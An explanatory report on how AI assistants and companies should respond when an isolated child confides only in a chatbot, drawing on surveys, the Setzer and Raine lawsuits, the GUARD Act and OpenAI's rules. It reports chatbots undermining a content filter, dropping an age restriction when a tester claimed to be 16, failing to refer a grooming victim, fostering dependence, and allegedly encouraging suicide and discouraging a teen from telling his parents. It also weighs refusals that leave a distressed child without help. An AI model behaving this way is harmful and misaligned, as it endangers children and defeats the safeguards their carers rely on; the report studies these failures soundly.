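# How an AI assistant should act when it is an isolated child's only confidant

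## Children who confide only in an assistant

An AI assistant is a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Children use assistants mostly for schoolwork, looking things up and fun. Some also tell an assistant about quarrels, worries and secrets, and a smaller number say they have nobody else to tell. For these children the assistant is a sole confidant, meaning the only one, human or machine, they say they can talk to about personal matters. How the assistant should treat such a child, and what the company behind it should do, are open questions.

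In an invented but ordinary case, a 13-year-old girl has used an assistant for homework since the start of the school year. At 11:40 on a school night, she writes that it has been a horrible day, that she isn't going to school tomorrow, and that the assistant is the only one she talks to. She doesn't mention hurting herself or say who else is in the house.

Her age is a common one for this. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of American children have used a chatbot by 13, the minimum age most chatbots set. It is also typical that she used the assistant for homework for months before confiding in it. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, found that among children who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT, only 9% did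 so from the first use, while 34% began after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times.

### What the sentence can mean

Children in very different positions could write that sentence. The girl may have no friends at school but two parents who would readily help if they knew. Many children keep quiet at home because they are embarrassed or do not want to be a burden. In a focus group run by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, a 17-year-old said she took some situations to ChatGPT because she did not want to "bug somebody else" with them (*Me, myself and AI*, 2025). A child like this may already have a trusted adult, which here means an adult she would be willing to tell and who is able to help. She lacks friends her own age and has not yet confided in her parents.

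She may instead have friends but no adult she can confide in. She eats lunch with the same four girls every day, but they are also 13, and there are things they cannot fix. Her parents may be ill, away or quick to dismiss her, or she may fear how they would react to a particular subject. Among the Australian teens (aged 13 to 17) who had used an AI tool, 29% of those who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or still working it out had told it things they had told nobody else, compared with 10% of straight teens. Herbert and colleagues had only 86 teens in the first group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it fits the ordinary observation that a child can live among kind adults and not be willing to tell any of them about a particular thing.

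If a parent hits a child, or someone else in the house is abusing her, advice to talk to her parents could make matters worse, and she needs an adult outside the home. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, so some of them were adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those with no friendships, in person or online, stood out for also tending to have no trusted adult outside the family. The association remained substantial after the researchers accounted for country, age, gender and how well the young people got on with their parents. So a friendless child is also likely to have fewer adults to turn to if her home is unsafe.

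A child who says she has no one else to talk to may be describing a bad week. Her best friend is on holiday, or the two of them have fallen out, and within days she will have someone to talk to again. A 14-year-old boy told Internet Matters that he liked chatbots for the times when "everyone's offline or everyone's out". He had people to talk to, but none of them were free at those times.

She may be exaggerating. Thirteen-year-olds say that nobody understands them and that they have literally no one, and some say it to see how others will respond. Even an exaggeration deserves some attention, since she chose to write it about herself late at night.

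A child who confides only in an assistant may or may not be in danger, which here means suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse, or threats or exploitation by another person. An isolated child can be unhappy and bored but safe, and still eat, sleep and go to school, while a child with close friends and devoted parents can be thinking about suicide. The girl's message gives evidence of isolation but not of danger, although refusing to go to school can have a serious cause. An assistant that treated every isolated child as endangered would raise alarms over many who are merely lonely, but if it assumed they were all safe, it would miss a child whose father hits her. Her isolation also makes the abuse harder to discover, because nobody else is close enough to notice.

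### How common it is

Three surveys come closest to counting these children. Each put a different question to a different group.

Internet Matters surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in the United Kingdom in April and May 2025, and 64% had used a chatbot. Twelve percent of those users agreed with the statement "I use AI chatbots because I don't have anyone else to speak to", which is about 77 children, or 8% of the whole sample. The share was 23% among users whom Internet Matters classed as vulnerable and 9% among the rest. Internet Matters classed children as vulnerable if they had a formal plan or extra support for special educational needs, or a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. The term does not mean that a child is neglected or friendless.

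The 23% is based on few children. Internet Matters gives the number of vulnerable users as 133 in one place and 188 in another. The lower figure fits its other results and would mean that about 30 children agreed. With a random sample of 133, the true share could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. The sample is large enough to show that vulnerable children agree more often than others, but not how much more often.

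Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 from 2 February to 4 March 2026. They asked the 1,539 who had used an assistant or a companion app (a chatbot product built to act as a friend, partner or character) for "the reasons why you have ever used" one. Six percent chose "I needed someone to talk to", which came with the explanation "like I didn't have anyone else I could talk to". If the sample mirrored the country, that would be more than 100,000 Australian children. Larger shares had wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing (12%) or to talk without being judged (10%).

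The 12% and 6% figures don't show that British children are twice as likely as Australian children to have nobody. People tend to agree with a statement more readily when a survey presents it on its own than when they have to pick it from a long list of reasons. The surveys also took place nearly a year apart and used different sampling methods.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teens aged 13 to 17 who lived with their parents, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Asked "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", 12% of all teens and 21% of Black teens said yes to "Get emotional support or advice". Among teens who used chatbots, the figure was 18%. The question does not ask whether the teen has anyone else to confide in, and it counts a teen who once asked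 how to apologise to a friend the same as one who writes every night. The result therefore does not confirm the British 12%, though journalists and campaigners could easily present the two figures as agreeing.

Children who have other people to talk to also take their feelings to chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 48% among children who found it harder to make friends, but still 31% among those who did not find it hard at all. In the British survey, 15% of users said they would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person, slightly more than the share who said they had no one else. Preferring a chatbot is different from having no one else to talk to, and this report is about children in the second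 situation.

The single survey item "no one else to talk to" records how a child describes her situation on the day she answers, and does not measure isolation. Responses can show roughly how many children are prepared to say this and which groups say it more often, but not whether it is true, how long it has been true, whether the child is in danger, or whether the chatbot had any part in it. To measure isolation, researchers ask a set of questions about friends, family and belonging whose reliability they have already checked. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital did this with 1,598 American teens in the summer of 2025, using validated scales for belonging and social support.

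Self-report surveys are also probably least accurate for children in unsafe homes, who have the most reason to confide in a machine. The Australian and both American surveys reached children through their parents. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) describes how the polling firm invited children through parents on its panel. In the Pew survey, 449 parents out of 2,067 eligible households did not consent to the researchers contacting their teen. Some surely had ordinary reasons, but a parent who is harming a child has a strong motive to refuse. Herbert and colleagues add that children may under-report their use of companion apps if they are hiding it from a parent.

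The figures suggest that between one in sixteen and one in eight children who use chatbots say they do so because they have no one else to turn to, depending on how the question is worded. Nobody knows how many of these children are isolated in the stricter sense, or how many are in danger.

### What an assistant can and cannot do

Children confide in general assistants as well as in companion apps, which are designed for it. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal, such as health advice or talking about their feelings, while only 8% of all the children had ever tried a companion app.

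Unlike most of the people in the girl's life, the assistant answers at twenty to twelve. It can ask her what happened and help her find words. A 14-year-old boy in the British focus groups used a chatbot this way when he could not work out how to say something kind to a friend. The assistant can also name a service that could help her. When researchers at Internet Matters, posing as a child, asked ChatGPT where to turn for help with restrictive eating, it gave them a link to Childline, the British helpline for children.

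The assistant knows little about the child. It has only what she types or says and the occasional picture she uploads. A teacher might notice that she has stopped eating lunch or that she flinches, but the assistant won't learn of either unless she mentions it. It hears only her side of any quarrel. Memory is now a common feature, so the assistant may be able to draw on earlier chats, but those may only be about schoolwork such as fractions. It may not know her name or her country, and without the country it cannot pick the right helpline.

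The assistant may also not know that the child is 13. None of the three chatbots that Internet Matters tested in 2025 (ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and the companion app character.ai) checked a user's age beyond asking for it at sign-up. One 14-year-old had opened a new character.ai account with what he thought was his mother's age. In another test, ChatGPT declined to give a supposed 15-year-old detailed sexual instructions, but dropped the restriction when the tester wrote that she had turned 16 at the weekend. Some companies have since begun to estimate age from account data and patterns of use, but these estimates can be too high or too low.

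The assistant also cannot visit the child, walk her to the school counsellor's door, or sit with her while she tells her mother. Following up is hard too, but not impossible. One character.ai chatbot sent the testers an unprompted message a day after a conversation about restrictive eating, asking how they were feeling. But if the child does not reply, the chatbot cannot find out why, whereas a friend or teacher could.

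### The model and the company

The model is the program that writes the assistant's replies to the girl. The company can also run other systems on her messages, and it decides what they do. For example, a classifier, a separate program, may score the conversation for signs of danger. If the score is high enough, the company may show her a helpline number, send the exchange to a human reviewer, or alert a parent who has linked an account to hers. In an ordinary chat, the model can't do these things itself unless the company has built a way for it to do so.

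A company's filter and its model can work against each other. In a test on character.ai with the profile of a 15-year-old girl, the chatbot had begun to answer a question about losing weight quickly when a notice replaced the answer, stating that the content "has been filtered". When the tester asked why, the chatbot replied that, in its opinion, some of what gets deleted is not really dangerous. This reply undermined a filter that had worked, even though the model had every reason to treat the user as a child.

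Even when a classifier detects self-harm, it protects nobody unless the company has decided how to respond to a high score. The eSafety Commissioner used its legal powers to question the providers of four popular companion apps in Australia. Herbert and colleagues report that three of the four did not direct users to support after detecting self-harm in their messages.

The division also matters for honesty. If the assistant says a secret is safe with it when the company's reviewers may read the chat, it has made the child a false promise, however kindly worded. If it says it has told someone who can help, but no system exists for doing that, the child may wait for help that isn't coming. The assistant can speak truthfully about privacy and help only if its developers have given it an accurate account of what the company does, through training or otherwise.

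The company's systems may well do nothing for the girl in the example, because her message mentions no self-harm or abuse and a classifier that looks for those would probably not flag it. Any help would then have to come from the assistant's reply and from whatever the company has decided in advance about children who write such things.

Some people think an assistant should not be a child's confidant at all, and should step back from the role and direct her to people she can talk to. Others think it should keep talking with her and use the conversation to help her reach someone. Supporters of parental alerts want the company to tell her parents when her chats suggest serious danger. People who model the assistant on helplines and school counsellors would keep what she says private, with exceptions she is told about before she confides.

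## The view that an assistant should not be a child's confidant

Common Sense Media, the American non-profit whose survey of children appears above, advises against anyone under 18 using companion apps. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, given on its behalf to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, Torney (2025) argued that a general chatbot such as ChatGPT also counts as an AI companion when someone uses it for mental health or emotional support. By that definition, the 13-year-old who writes to her homework assistant at 11:40 at night is using a companion. Torney asked companies to limit under-18s' access to companion features, including chats about mental health and emotional support.

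An assistant built on this advice could still help the girl with fractions. When she wrote that it was the only one she talked to, it would kindly tell her, in a few lines, to talk to a person about this, and it would name some people and services. It would not ask why her day had been so horrible.

### Why supporters want the assistant to step back

The case starts with the way a chatbot writes "I", describes feelings, agrees with the user and then asks another question. Torney argues that these habits create emotional bonds, especially with teens, who are looking for approval and acceptance. His evidence is what chatbots wrote to testers, so it does not show what children believe about them. Most 13-year-olds could probably say that ChatGPT is a program, but the worry applies to them too. A girl who has described her day to a chatbot that answers warmly may feel that she has told someone,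 and end the day without telling another person.

A school counsellor who hears about abuse has training, a supervisor and usually a legal duty to act. A child who tells a chatbot has nobody in that role. In one of Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp, a tester with a 14-year-old's account described grooming by a teacher. The chatbot kept asking curious questions and never suggested telling an adult. Another tester said they were about to kill themselves. Meta AI told them they had to talk to someone but offered no crisis service, and when asked, it said the chat was private. It gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five of the conversations that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm.

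Torney says such failures are more likely in long conversations, because a model can take in only so much text at a time and the growing chat history pushes out the safety instructions. Developers can prevent that loss by resending the instructions at every turn, though the model may still follow them less reliably after hundreds of messages. This matters most when the assistant is a child's only confidant, because a child with nobody else to talk to is likely to have the longest chats. A company that tests its safeguards on ten-message conversations learns little about how its assistant will answer a child who has written every night for months.

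Supporters also fear that an assistant that works well will weaken a child's reason to look for company. The pain of loneliness is part of what gets a child to sit at a different lunch table or accept a dull invitation. Torney calls companions "a frictionless alternative to the messiness of human relationships". Bruce Perry, a 17-year-old from Arkansas who uses AI every day, made a similar point in a story carried by Fortune (2025), saying he could imagine a child who grows up with AI "not seeing a reason to go to the park". Torney adds that chatbots can discourage users from seeking outside help, since that would mean leaving the platform. A company could fix that by no longer rewarding long sessions, but even an honest and careful assistant might leave a child with less reason to seek out other people. Finding out whether it does would require studying children's behaviour over months,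 which can't be done with invented teen accounts.

Companies reply that turning away a distressed child could do harm. Torney calls this argument "false and cynical", arguing that refusing to give unqualified guidance protects vulnerable users. He offers no evidence of what children do after a refusal. His organisation, Common Sense Media, concedes in its assessment of Character.AI that the app may help with loneliness, but warns that the claim rests "on shaky ground".

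Torney says no teen should use a chatbot for mental health support until models get dramatically better at spotting symptoms, intervening safely and putting the user's wellbeing before engagement. His team ran its tests in 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so anyone who cites the missed warning signs as evidence needs newer results. Better models alone would not make anyone accountable for the child, and they might make chatbots a more attractive substitute for people.

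### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been confiding for days on end in a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*, she alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually manipulative relationship and, shortly before his death, had told him it loved him and urged him to return to it. Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports that her lawyers also argued the app had few or no means of protecting him or of telling an adult how often he chatted and about what.

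Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds, and the judge refused. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants settled four other cases as well. The court papers did not disclose the terms, and Character.AI declined to comment. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, and no reopening has been reported. Because of the settlement, no jury will weigh Garcia's evidence about the chatbot's part in her son's death.

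Adam Raine's case is closer to the girl's, because he used a general assistant and began with schoolwork. Torney describes a slow change from questions about college majors and careers to emotional support. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their lawyers' announcement, the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* adds the parents' allegation that ChatGPT dissuaded him from telling them. If that is true, the assistant steered him away from the two adults most likely to act, which is worse than failing to send him to people who could help.

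On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. The company wrote that its priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The case is still open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others against the company, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By late July there were about two dozen such suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge was only beginning to plan the next steps in litigation that could last years. In October eight state attorneys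 general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these suits with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

In both lawsuits, the families say that a child told a chatbot things no adult in his life knew, and that the chatbot did not bring an adult in. Companies can look for this specific failure, although lawsuits over deaths can't show how often confiding in a chatbot ends badly or how many children it has helped, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Withdrawal is one response to the failure, but Torney himself points to another when he notes that OpenAI had Adam's payment details and could have built a way to contact his family.

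### Character.AI's restriction on under-18s

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Teens could still make videos and stories with the characters. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how such chat might affect teens "even when content controls work perfectly". It acted on the possibility of such an effect without claiming to have found one. About 10% of its 20 million users stood to lose the feature.

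Character AI first limited teens to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit to zero. Minors could still read their old chats. To find users who had lied about their age, the company planned to analyse their behaviour, bring in an outside verification firm and, if those methods failed, use facial recognition and identity documents, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. The Australian regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force from 25 November.

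Some young users grieved. Olga Lopez, 13, said she was losing "the memories I had with these bots", and another teen wrote of crying for days. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* also quotes one who used the app for comfort "when I can't talk to my friends or therapist", so even a teen with friends and a therapist sometimes had nobody to talk to. These few quotations don't show how common such feelings were. Many others had probably used the app for play, since Childmags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* describes it, before the restriction, as a popular form of "AI entertainment". The restriction applied to all of them because the company had no rule for distinguishing children who were writing vampire stories from those who had nobody else to confide in.

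### The GUARD Act

Some US senators want to write such a restriction into law. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, announced the *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) the day before Character.AI's decision. The bill would bar companies from giving anyone under 18 access to an AI companion. Medill (2026), a student news service in Washington, reported that Hawley shared the accounts of bereaved families and then said, "This has got to stop." The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

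The committee also rewrote the definition of a companion chatbot. The original text covered chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship or "therapeutic communication". Under the version of 11 May, a chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets one of two other conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

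The wording on emotional disclosures could cover the girl's assistant. It has no persona and does not claim to love her, but she is telling it about a horrible day, and a sympathetic reply may count as simulated emotional interaction. The company would then have to freeze its existing accounts on the day the law took effect and restore only those whose owners proved they were adults. A typed birth date would not be enough proof, and each violation could cost the company up to $250,000. The girl would lose her homework help too, unless the company offered minors a separate version without the emotional interaction. The text does not provide for ending a minor's access gradually or referring the minor to someone else.

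The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects penalties of this size to make firms restrict more than they need to. It argues that smaller developers in particular may block young users entirely or switch off conversational features, and that a family that wants such a tool to help an isolated teenager practise social interaction would face intrusive checks. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes excluding minors from AI companions on the grounds that companions can benefit them as therapists, tutors or coaches. The two sides also disagree about whether a companion is any good as a therapist.

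The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote in late June, and no report of one has appeared since. The House passed a competing package on children's online safety in June by 267 votes to 117, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). In August another Senate panel advanced four more proposals, on addictive design and chatbots. These are likely to clash with the House's version, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. New York's legislature also passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors in June.

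### What withdrawal does to the isolated child

Suppose the assistant stops discussing anything personal with the girl. If she has two willing parents, she may well go to them eventually, as supporters of withdrawal expect. If she is afraid of her father, loneliness may still push her to look for someone to talk to, but she has fewer safe adults to turn to, and she has lost the one listener that could have told her about a helpline.

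Losing access to a chatbot can itself be dangerous for a child. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Garcia's son became despondent when she took away his phone as a punishment for misbehaving at school. After his death, she interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. The article also reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some children might be at risk of self-harm when Character.AI cut them off, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. This was a prediction, and there seems to be no published count of what happened to those children afterwards. The warning applies more strongly to a child who has come to depend on a chatbot than to one who has only just started confiding in it.

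She may also go elsewhere. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had already told a reporter that the company had lost many of its under-18 users because of earlier protections, such as filtered characters and limits on romantic conversations. Those teens may have gone back to their friends, given up chatbots or moved to an app with fewer rules, but nobody appears to have measured which. The risk is higher if only the careful companies withdraw, because a child looking for a chatbot to talk to will then find only the less careful ones. Supporters of a law can fairly answer that this is why they want one rule for every company.

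A child can instead lie about her age to keep using the assistant, but if she passes as an adult, she loses the protections the company keeps for minors. If she later writes about hurting herself, the company will treat her as an adult and will not alert a parent. Stronger age checks would catch more of these children, but every adult who has to prove their age would lose some privacy.

### When a user of an adults-only service says she is 13

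Some children will get past any age check, and a lonely child who talks to an assistant every night will sooner or later mention her age. The GUARD Act has no specific rule for when a user the company has verified as an adult writes that she is 13, so the company has to decide in advance what happens next.

If a user with an adult account says she is 13, the chatbot should take her seriously. Children have an obvious reason to claim to be older when they sign up, and few adults gain anything by claiming to be 13. She might be joking or writing fiction, so the chatbot can ask her once, plainly, whether she is 13, and the company can recheck her age. Sexual or romantic role-play and other adult features should stop immediately, without waiting for the check to finish.

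The service doesn't have to keep the child as a user next week, but locking her account as soon as she reveals her age would be a mistake. She has just told the truth, and being locked out would teach her to say she is 18 next time. The service should first ask whether she is safe tonight and whether there is an adult she could tell. It should give her a helpline for her country and explain what will happen to her account and when. It should also let her keep her old chats, since they may help her explain things to a counsellor later. If she says she is in danger, the chatbot should keep talking with her until she has reached a helpline or an adult.

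The GUARD Act's heavy fines could make that harder. A company that kept talking to a girl it had found to be 13, even for 20 minutes to get her to a helpline, would be giving a minor access to a companion under the act. Its lawyers might well prefer to lock her out immediately. Legislators who want a careful exit would have to provide for it in the bill.

### A gradual exit

Supporters of withdrawal can accept most of this, because their view is about where the child should end up and allows a slow exit. Character.AI's exit took almost four weeks, and an assistant could use a similar period for a supported handover, in which it stays until the child has reached the next helper. The girl might choose between an aunt and the school counsellor, draft a two-line message to whichever she picks, and tell the assistant the next day whether she sent it. The assistant's replies on personal matters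 would get shorter as she talked more to that person, until it was back to helping with fractions.

During those weeks the assistant would be doing roughly what the other side wants it to do all along. The two views differ once the deadline arrives and she still hasn't told anyone. A strict supporter of withdrawal would end the personal conversations anyway, arguing that repeated extensions are how a child comes to depend on a chatbot. Ending them is easier to defend for a child who confided for the first time last night than for one who has written every evening for a year. For the second child, a fixed date makes sense only if someone is ready to take over by then.

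## The view that it should keep talking and help the child reach people

Other people would set no deadline. They think the assistant should talk with the girl about her horrible day, help with whatever it can tonight, and use the conversation to bring her closer to telling a person. They don't want it to refuse the subject or become her friend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has written much of this view into its rules.

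### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules for users of all ages that fit the girl's message. When a user brings up mental health, the model should acknowledge the feeling, help the user explore it and, where appropriate, gently suggest further support. It should not diagnose the user or pretend to know what they are going through, and it should "never change or quit the conversation".

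OpenAI illustrates this with an invented user who writes about suicide. It rejects a reply in which the assistant says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a helpline number. The reply it approves also gives a helpline, but only after responding to what the user wrote. So an assistant that gives a child a correct referral and nothing else can still break the rule.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people. The assistant may not enter any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user says their friends never understand and is thinking of dropping them all. The approved reply suggests telling the friends how it feels, or talking to someone else the user trusts. The rejected reply agrees that people let you down and invites the user to focus on their relationship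 with the assistant.

No developer or user can override the section on real-world ties, but the mental health guidance is a default that a developer can replace. A company that builds a homework app on OpenAI's model could therefore tell it to change the subject whenever a child mentions her feelings.

With OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published on 18 December, the company added its Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. They rest on four commitments:

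- to put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- to promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources;
- to treat teens like teens, without condescending to them or treating them as adults;
- to be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The commitment to real-world support most clearly separates this view from plain companionship. It can conflict with the commitment to treat teens like teens, since a 13-year-old may have decided, for reasons she finds good, to tell nobody. CDO Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the models must put safety ahead of autonomy when there is a risk of harm. The girl has so far given no sign of danger, so the assistant can encourage her to tell someone but should leave the choice to her.

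OpenAI also tells the model to take extra care when a teen asks it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. According to CDO Magazine, the model may not give advice that would help a teen hide such behaviour from parents or caregivers. What this forbids depends on what counts as unsafe. If the girl has stopped eating and wants an excuse for skipping dinner, the assistant should decline to invent one, say why, and keep talking. If she has a crush on a classmate and doesn't want her mother to know, the rule doesn't apply, because nothing unsafe is going on. Nor should the rule stop the assistant from helping a girl who wants to ring a helpline without her violent father finding out, since she is hiding an attempt to get safe. A model that applied the rule whenever it saw the words "don't tell my dad" would wrongly refuse to help her.

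According to the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when a credible risk arises, the model should encourage the involvement of "parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals" and make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care. The model can therefore suggest an adult from outside the home if the child is in danger there.

OpenAI tightened its rules on 18 August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's age prediction places under 18. This version is supposed to avoid romantic talk, avoid fostering emotional dependence, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Emotional dependence here means relying on the assistant for comfort in a way that is hard to stop and crowds out other relationships or activities.

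All of this describes what OpenAI intends, but testers have found that ChatGPT still talks to teens like a friend. OpenAI has begun to publish results from tests of its models against the teen rules, and the areas it lists are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. A model could do well in all of these areas and still encourage a lonely child to depend on it.

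The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, told OpenAI that children might benefit from AI tools "if they are balanced with human interactions", and that trusted adults should supervise and discuss their use. A child whose only confidant is an assistant has neither that balance nor that supervision, so his comment supports helping her find people more than it supports the conversations.

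Anthropic takes a similar line with adults. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Under it, Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or over, and the reflection test suits adults better than children, because a 13-year-old may sincerely endorse a habit that she will regret at 16. Showing care is also harder to reconcile with OpenAI's teen rules, because a child could easily take it as a sign that the AI has feelings.

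### Three replies to the same message

A refusing reply to the girl might read: "I'm sorry you had a bad day. I can't help with personal problems, but a parent, a school counsellor or a helpline can." This may all be true, but the assistant still doesn't know what happened, so it can't tell whether a parent is the right person to suggest. At 11:40 at night, the counsellor is asleep and her parents may be too. The girl learns that the assistant will discuss fractions but not her bad day, and she is left to think about it alone until morning.

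A reply that sounds like a friend's could mislead the child, even though she would probably prefer it. Suppose the assistant wrote, "I hate that they did this to you. You can tell me anything, and I'll always be here." The assistant doesn't hate anything, at least not in the sense she will understand, and it doesn't yet know whether anyone did anything to her. It also won't always be there. Parents with a linked account can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable to their teen, and companies retire models and withdraw features, as happened to users of Character.AI. Telling her she can say "anything" also suggests a secrecy that the company may not provide.

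OpenAI approves a milder reply to a user who feels a little lonely tonight. The assistant offers to talk about what is on the user's mind or about something else, and asks what would help most. It doesn't mention other people, which seems fine for an adult who is lonely for an evening. The same reply is a good opening for a child who says she has nobody else, but the assistant then has to help her reach other people.

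A helping reply could start with: "That sounds like a horrible day. Do you want to tell me what happened?"

### The first night

A reply meant to help the child reach people first takes her feelings seriously. A child confiding for the first time may be testing whether it is worth doing, and if the assistant immediately gives her a phone number, she may decide it isn't. Helpline counsellors also begin by listening. OpenAI asks its models to start with the user's feelings but cites no experiment on the order, so for a chatbot, starting this way is a matter of judgement. The reply describes her day and leaves out how the assistant feels about it. OpenAI's sample replies often open with "I'm sorry", but few 13-year-olds would mistake that for a claim to consciousness, so banning the phrase would probably do little good.

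Suppose she answers that the two girls she is doing a science presentation with have made a new group chat without her. In the changing room, one of them read aloud a message from it about her. The presentation is tomorrow, in second lesson.

The assistant now has a likely explanation, but a child who has had a cruel day at school may also have a frightening home. It should ask plainly whether she has thought about hurting herself, whether anyone is hurting or scaring her, and who is at home tonight. It needs the answers to decide what to do next, and she may not volunteer them. Studies of screening in schools have found no sign that asking about suicide gives a child the idea, as adults sometimes worry it will, although no chatbot asked the questions in those studies. Whether to ask every isolated child, including those who have only mentioned a bad day, is a matter of judgement. The argument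 for asking is that most children will feel only a moment's awkwardness, and a few will get an opening they would not have made for themselves.

The assistant should use the same message to tell her who might see the chat, so that she knows before she answers. OpenAI says its parental controls can alert parents when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, including possible self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These alerts require a linked account, and a girl who set hers up alone may not have one. If the assistant can't tell whether her account is linked, it can say: "I'm an AI, so I can't ring anyone or come over. This chat isn't completely private. If your account is linked to a parent's and it looks like you're in serious danger, they might get a message." If she is afraid of her father, she needs to know this before she writes about him.

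The case for warning the child that somebody may read what she writes rests more on honesty than on any expected benefit. In its rules for all users, OpenAI counts it as misleading to withhold something that would materially change the user's understanding. A girl who thinks she is writing in a diary would want to know that somebody may read it. The warning may also make some children say less, which would do the most harm to those with the most to tell. Waiting until she has disclosed something would avoid this, but she would lose the chance to decide whether to disclose it.

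She replies that it's nothing like that, and that her mum is asleep. The assistant can accept this without treating it as settled. If she had written that someone at home was hitting her, it would have dropped any idea of waking her parents and helped her reach a helpline or an adult elsewhere. If she had written that she might kill herself tonight, it would have put getting her to emergency services or a crisis line before everything else, and kept talking with her while she made contact. OpenAI likewise has its models urge teens to contact emergency services or crisis resources when there is imminent risk, meaning that someone may die or be seriously hurt very soon unless somebody acts.

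Since she seems safe, the assistant turns to tomorrow. She asks it to write to the school as her mother and report her ill. It should decline, because the message would be a forgery and would keep her mother from learning that anything was wrong. One missed day isn't obviously the "unsafe behaviour" OpenAI has in mind, but ordinary honesty is enough reason to refuse. The assistant can instead offer to help her write to the science teacher and ask to give her part separately because of a problem in the group. They finish three sentences, and she decides to send them before breakfast.

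Supporters of this view think practical help matters because she has to get through the next ten hours whatever anyone decides about the long run. Going to school also puts her near most of the adults she knows outside her family. But if the reading aloud was the latest episode in months of bullying, she might be better off staying home for the morning, with her mother knowing why, so the assistant should ask whether this has happened before.

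Next the assistant looks for one person the girl could bear to tell. "Talk to a trusted adult" is poor wording, because a child who thought of someone that way would probably have told them already. The assistant might ask who at school is nice to her, even a little, and add that it doesn't have to be her mum. She mentions the librarian, who lets her sit inside at lunch. The assistant asks what the librarian is like when someone is upset, because it has only the girl's account to judge by. It stops at one name because a list of five would leave a tired child with another decision to make, though nobody seems to have compared one suggestion with five.

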